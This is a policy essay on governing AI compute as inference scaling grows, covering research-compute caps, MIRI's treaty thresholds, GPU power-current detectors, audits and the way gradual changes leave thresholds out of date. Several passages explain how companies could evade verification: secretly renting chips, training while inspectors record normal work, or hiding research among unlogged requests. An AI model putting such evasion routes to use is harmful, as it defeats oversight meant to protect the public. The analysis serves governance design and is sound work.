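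In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. They want governments to use that year to agree on stronger measures. The invented company would have to cut its capabilities research by 77%. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development, and would have to cut that share by 70% if all of it went to capabilities research. Customers would at first benefit from the extra capacity but would wait longer for better models.

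Companies could also free up compute for safety research by using less of it to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare this with taking the compute from capabilities research. In the main case, the probability of a catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed, and taking compute from customers lowers it to 51%. Of the policies tested, the best one that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. These figures depend on an assumed level of danger, so they are useful for comparing policies rather than predicting outcomes. They also don't establish whether the cap is worthwhile, because its main purpose is to give governments more time.

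The plan depends on auditors finding all the compute a company uses. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that auditors must confirm both what the chips they know about did and that the company isn't using others. A company could secretly rent chips or have a competitor's model do its research. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so there is plenty elsewhere that a company could use.

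Dean and Larsen accept that a company determined to cheat could get around their basic method. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later moving the disclosures into financial reports, where false statements carry more serious penalties.

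### Separate limits on training and post-training

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take around a week to reach that threshold, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident.

The post-training limit applies to models that exist before the treaty takes effect. Many people already have the weights of such models, so governments can't stop people from using them, but the draft treaty relies on governments being able to prevent large modifications. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took an estimated 7×10^23 FLOP, seven times the limit. Without a separate limit, a developer could improve an existing model in the same way.

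*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Only MIRI's proposal bans post-training above a specific amount of compute. Two others allow training up to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's training limit, but also restrict processing speed. The stricter speed limit, 10^19 FLOP per second, is roughly the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. A speed limit can restrict inference as well as training, depending on which computers it covers.

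Under MIRI's proposed treaty, people could still run existing models for as long as they liked. Ruiloba Portilla thinks this weakens the training limit less than Ord feared. He estimates that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 16,000 times as much inference compute to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP, and that the gains would probably level off before it caught up. He still advises anyone setting a threshold to allow for some increase in capability from inference.

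This proposal would restrict developers much more than the others would. By the estimates Ruiloba Portilla uses, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9×10^24 FLOP to train, so a developer could not legally train a similar model from scratch. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5×10^23 FLOP, so training a similar model would need approval. Both are far less capable than the best models of 2026.

### Watching data centres

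The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that governments can verify limits on compute more easily than many other rules because compute is measurable and few companies have large amounts of it. One method is to measure the electricity supplied to a chip. Ansari gave energy monitoring the lowest rating because no provider offers it for individual requests, but an inspector could install a sensor without relying on the provider's software.

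Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into a chip for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings made while the chip was idle or running inference, then tested it on training, including training disguised in five ways. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short segments that contained training. When training alternated with inference, it found all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

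The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A site with 10,000 chips and a separate detector for each could have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine the signals or ignore brief alarms. An operator could also defeat the system by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded what they believed was normal work.

The detector treats all inference as permitted, so it would not detect a company running a model to generate training data. It would suit a simpler rule, such as the temporary pause in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, during which companies might have to spend all their compute on inference. An auditor checking Dean and Larsen's disclosures would still need the logs to find out what the inference was for.

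Inspections are also easier when AI work happens in a few places. Ord expects inference scaling to spread the work over more sites, because copies of a model can run separately. So far, the largest sites have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* described xAI's first Colossus site, which needed about 300 megawatts, as the largest known. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, which had the computing power of roughly 1.1 million H100s by Cottier and Bye's comparison. That is about two thirds of the total compute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

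Even so, Nvidia is expected to produce about 20 times the compute at Colossus 2 in 2026 alone, so most of the world's AI chips must be elsewhere. The growth of the largest sites shows that companies still want concentrated compute, but inference could be spreading at the same time. Inspectors who visited only the 20 largest sites might see most of the biggest training runs but miss much of the inference.

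MIRI's treaty would avoid part of this problem by requiring oversight of clusters larger than 16 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. This limit would cover a single rack of 72 newer chips, which can serve hundreds of users. But inspectors would then have a very large number of sites to check.

### Looking at what people ask

An electricity sensor reveals almost nothing about a provider's customers, but it can't identify someone planning an attack. A person or a program has to examine the requests to do that, and the requests may concern an illness, a lawsuit or a business secret. Ansari compares this to monitoring people's communications and says it is unclear how much of it European and American privacy laws would allow.

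Providers already keep some of this material. OpenAI stores logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse, although approved customers can opt out. Google keeps requests and answers for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos, on its cloud service, regardless of the model developer's own practice. Caparelli Piochi's proposed reasoning logs would add to these records and may contain private details that the final answers leave out.

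Dean and Larsen propose not logging the text of conversations when a provider has promised not to keep it. This protects customers such as hospitals and law firms, but a company could try to hide its own research among these unlogged requests. Preventing this would require letting auditors read at least some of the confidential text.

Leicht warned soon after OpenAI announced o3 that inference scaling would make state surveillance easier, because anyone who wanted the best answers would need a large cluster and governments could watch those clusters. He thought this surveillance might prevent misuse until costs fell and people could run capable models elsewhere. He added that governments rarely give up such powers. By November 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency was reporting attacks with cheap open models, so the period when surveillance could prevent misuse may already be ending. Monitoring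 large services is still useful for the most capable closed models, but it would miss many attackers while still affecting ordinary customers.

Technical methods could reduce the conflict between privacy and verification. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that an inspector's device record coded fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. The inspector later picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would probably have produced it. The paper offers three ways to do this while keeping the content confidential. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, still a working draft, describes another system, which rival governments could add to existing data centres. Both systems would help to confirm that chips were doing only the declared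 work, but they would not reveal whether a customer's request was dangerous.

### Models on private hardware

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider can count tokens, check identities or store logs. Ansari concludes that only controls on the hardware could reach such users. Caparelli Piochi would ask the developers of open-weight models to publish information about reasoning budgets, but those developers can't control the budgets users choose.

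A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to avoid monitoring under MIRI's treaty, could run 16 copies of the 40-billion-weight model from the H20 example. With just one user per copy, the cluster would generate about 117 million tokens a day. That is more than twice the 50 million tokens AISI allowed for one attempt at a cyber task, a limit that also counted the text its agents read. A model of that size would be weaker than the best closed models, but its owner could run it for weeks.

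People can also combine smaller machines through networks such as Petals, which split a model's work across computers in different places. To cover these users, governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, which would mean inspecting universities, small companies and eventually people's homes.

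## How gradual changes add up

No single year's shift towards inference justifies a step as extreme as monitoring private homes, or even a milder one such as lowering a training-compute threshold. But models reason for somewhat longer each year, and these increases compound, while laws, test results and business plans often stay the same.

People who stress continuity have a reasonable case. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that what developers scale up changes slightly from time to time. He said they mainly scaled up pre-training from 2020 to 2023, then in 2024 began to scale up reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. Heim told ChinaTalk that the new approach coexists with the old one. He compared it to the semiconductor industry, where transistors kept shrinking although the techniques changed.

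Ord quotes Amodei's remark and disagrees with it. He thinks it is a mistake to see inference scaling as what his earlier Forethought essay called an "implementation detail" in a longer story about compute. His reasons are that the benefit of extra inference depends on the task, users can choose how much to buy, and someone has to pay for it again with every use. They disagree less than it seems, because Amodei was describing a new kind of training, which a developer pays for once, while Ord is mostly concerned with the cost of running the resulting models.

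Whichever of them is right, gradual changes will add up as long as the shift continues in the same direction and nobody adjusts the rules it affects. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that American chip controls, like compute thresholds, are based on the assumption that scaling up training is the main way to make models more capable. Such rules can become slightly less accurate each year without ever obviously failing.

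### Five years of doubling

Suppose that the amount of inference a model can usefully spend on a task doubles every year. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 1.16 if one uses his token counts. If r is this exchange rate, then

equivalent increase in training compute = (increase in inference)^(1/r)

Doubling the inference is therefore worth 1.6 to 1.8 times as much training compute. After five years, the inference budget is 32 times as large, which is worth 12 to 20 times the training:

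| Year | Inference budget | Equivalent increase in training | Training needed to match a 10^25 FLOP model from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 5.5 to 6.1×10^24 FLOP |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 3.0 to 3.7×10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | 8 | 4.4 to 6.0 | 1.7 to 2.3×10^24 FLOP |
| 5 | 32 | 12 to 20 | 5.0 to 8.4×10^23 FLOP |

If the EU's threshold were still 10^25 FLOP in year 5, a model trained with a twentieth to a twelfth of that compute could match a model trained at the threshold in year 0.

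The yearly doubling is an assumption. Ruiloba Portilla found that useful inference budgets generally grew, but not at a steady rate. The early jumps were much larger. Ord notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, which OpenAI had released three months before it demonstrated o3. Jumps like that can't continue for long. Epoch AI expected growth in the compute used for reasoning training to slow from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year, the growth rate of training compute as a whole. If useful inference budgets also grew fourfold a year, five years of growth would be worth a 140- to 390-fold increase in training compute.

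The calculation also assumes a constant exchange rate, although both versions come from one score on one science test. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies the trade to one for one, so five years of doubling would be worth the full factor of 32. Finally, the calculation assumes that the gains don't level off. This is probably safe for many tasks at a 32-fold increase, which is 1.5 orders of magnitude, since Ord puts the usual plateau at a few orders of magnitude. It would be unwise to extend the calculation to ten years of doubling, which would be a thousandfold increase.

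Better algorithms add to the effect. Amodei says his team estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 1.68 each year, and he thinks progress has sped up since. That is close to the yearly effect of inference in the example. Together, the two would be like multiplying training compute by about 2.8 to 3.1 each year, or 160 to 265 over five years. These figures may count some progress twice, because some of the better algorithms are what let models reason for longer.

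### Why one year is easy to miss

A factor of 1.6 to 1.8 is about as large as the errors in the figures regulators use. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are within 30% of the actual amount. Two developers could therefore both declare 10^25 FLOP when one had used 7.7×10^24 and the other 1.43×10^25, or 1.9 times as much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that companies report these numbers themselves, and that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check them.

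Outsiders' estimates are even less precise. Each of Ruiloba Portilla's bands covered about a threefold range of training compute, so one year's change in the example would move a model only about halfway across a band. He warns that the errors for closed models are large enough to affect his estimate of the exchange rate, and that the public data are too sparse to tell whether the rate is changing. Five years' change would cover more than two bands and be much easier to see, but by then the law would have been out of date for some time.

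Regular reviews can miss the change too. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute rules at least once a year, because they can become too loose as well as too strict. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions that often. But if reviewers ask only what has changed since the previous year, they could find a change of a factor of 1.7 each time and reasonably leave the definition alone. After five such reviews, the total change would be a factor of 14. Reviewers need to compare the present with the year lawmakers chose the number.

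### An older limit that went out of date

The United States had a similar problem with computer exports in the 1990s. James Lewis, in *H200*, describes controls based on a limit on computing speed, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Chips improved so quickly that officials had to keep updating the limit, and buyers could get around it by combining chips that fell below it.

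Lewis compares the MTOPS limit with today's controls on AI chips, not with training-compute thresholds. He also argues that such controls usually backfire, and most of his examples are failures. The limit is only partly comparable to training-compute thresholds. Faster computers visibly exceeded it, which gave exporters a reason to complain. But when extra inference makes a model below a threshold more capable, its training compute stays the same, and its developer has no reason to ask for a lower threshold.

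Developers above the threshold have a reason to ask for a higher one, and there will be more of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator could therefore face growing pressure to raise the threshold while inference scaling strengthens the case for lowering it.

Legal researchers consider this kind of failure normal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that some legal definitions for earlier technologies became useless or even counterproductive when regulators were slow to update them. LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects an AI law to stop covering its intended targets unless someone keeps updating it.

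### How the effects reinforce one another

The example so far treats inference only as a substitute for training, but in practice a change in one area also affects others, starting with price. Epoch AI imagines a programming job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it. If the cost falls tenfold a year, at the fast end of Epoch AI's range, the same job costs $500 two years later. Many more people can then afford a job that only a large organisation would have paid for at first.

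Falling prices make old test results less informative. In AISI's computer security example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose the price of running that model halves every year and an attacker spends the same amount on each attempt. The attacker can buy twice as many tokens each year, which adds about 5 percentage points to the success rate. Between four and five years after the test, the attacker can afford 50 million tokens per attempt, but the published result is still 5%.

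Decisions based on the test then become less sound. A developer may have chosen weak safeguards because 5% seemed tolerable. If the model is closed, the developer can retest it and restrict access. But it can't take back released weights, so its decision has to remain safe at whatever budgets people can afford for as long as they use the model.

In Europe, an outdated threshold also leaves regulators with less evidence for correcting it. As inference lets models with less training do more, a dangerous model is more likely to fall below the AI Act's threshold, where its developer doesn't have to test for systemic risks. The Commission then has less information for deciding which models to designate as posing systemic risk.

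Using inference during training can keep the process going, because each year's extra inference then starts from a better model. Heim also told ChinaTalk that training and deployment would become harder to distinguish as developers used existing models to produce data and feedback for new ones. A law that counts only one kind of compute would then depend more on how companies label their work.

Some effects work in the opposite direction. Larger inference budgets increase demand for chips, and the resulting shortage raised rental prices in 2026, which makes large budgets less affordable. Companies also notice quickly when their plans go out of date. If a flat-rate subscriber's token use doubled every year and the cost per token stayed the same, serving that subscriber would cost 32 times as much after five years. No company would wait that long to respond, and Anthropic has already tightened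 its subscribers' limits. Regulators don't lose money each month that a threshold is out of date, so the argument that gradual changes add up applies more strongly to laws and safety tests than to business plans.

### What cancels the effect and what delays it

Diminishing returns can stop the effect for a particular model and task, but the point at which scores level off has been moving. Tillman expects that, as models learn to recognise small improvements, more kinds of work will benefit from using more compute than the model used in training. If he is right, each generation of models will have a higher limit than the last, and diminishing returns will delay the accumulation of gradual changes rather than end it.

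Larger models benefit from inference too, so they should mostly stay ahead. This largely cancels the effect on a relative threshold, which is meant to identify the most capable models. Training compute is also growing faster than the 1.6 to 1.8 times a year in the example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. None of this helps an absolute threshold, which is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

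Added computing capacity can prevent the shortage that larger inference budgets would otherwise cause. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the year to mid-2026, and the budget for each task doubles annually, the number of tasks the chips can handle still grows 2.3-fold a year. After five years it would be about 64 times as large. Even if capacity growth slows, as Epoch AI expects, the number of tasks will keep rising as long as capacity more than doubles each year. But the same chips let more people buy large budgets, so old test results go out of date sooner.

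Regulators could cancel the effect on an absolute threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it. In the example, the Commission would need to lower its threshold to between 5×10^23 and 8.4×10^23 FLOP by year five, which would probably cover many harmless models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses setting the threshold lower from the start, as a safety buffer, because improvements made after training could have the same effect as using 5 to 30 times the training compute. If inference used up the buffer at the example's rate, a fivefold buffer would last about three years and a 30-fold buffer six or seven.

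Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them make good use of large amounts of inference. A law might cover any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any such reasoning model pre-trained with more than 10^24. The lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek-R1. But so many developers now train their models to reason that it would become the main threshold. Because it is a hundred times lower, it would last eight or nine years in the example before it had the same problem. In the Forethought essay, Ord also considers counting inference at deployment, but objects that the law would then depend on how someone used a model, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

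An index could make the revisions automatic, much as governments adjust payments for inflation. Some researchers have proposed defining a threshold in "effective compute", such as 10^25 FLOP at the efficiency of 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, because someone first has to choose a measure of performance. With reasoning models, they would also have to choose a token budget. Regular reviews are more practical, and a survey of US federal agencies found that agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear deadline.

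Regulators could also rely more on tests of what models can do with large inference budgets. Ord thinks the EU's AI Act would allow this but California's SB 53 would not. Such tests would measure the combined effect of training, algorithms and inference, so no one would have to estimate an exchange rate. As larger budgets became affordable, regulators would still have to repeat the tests on existing models, including those that developers no longer sell but other people can still run.
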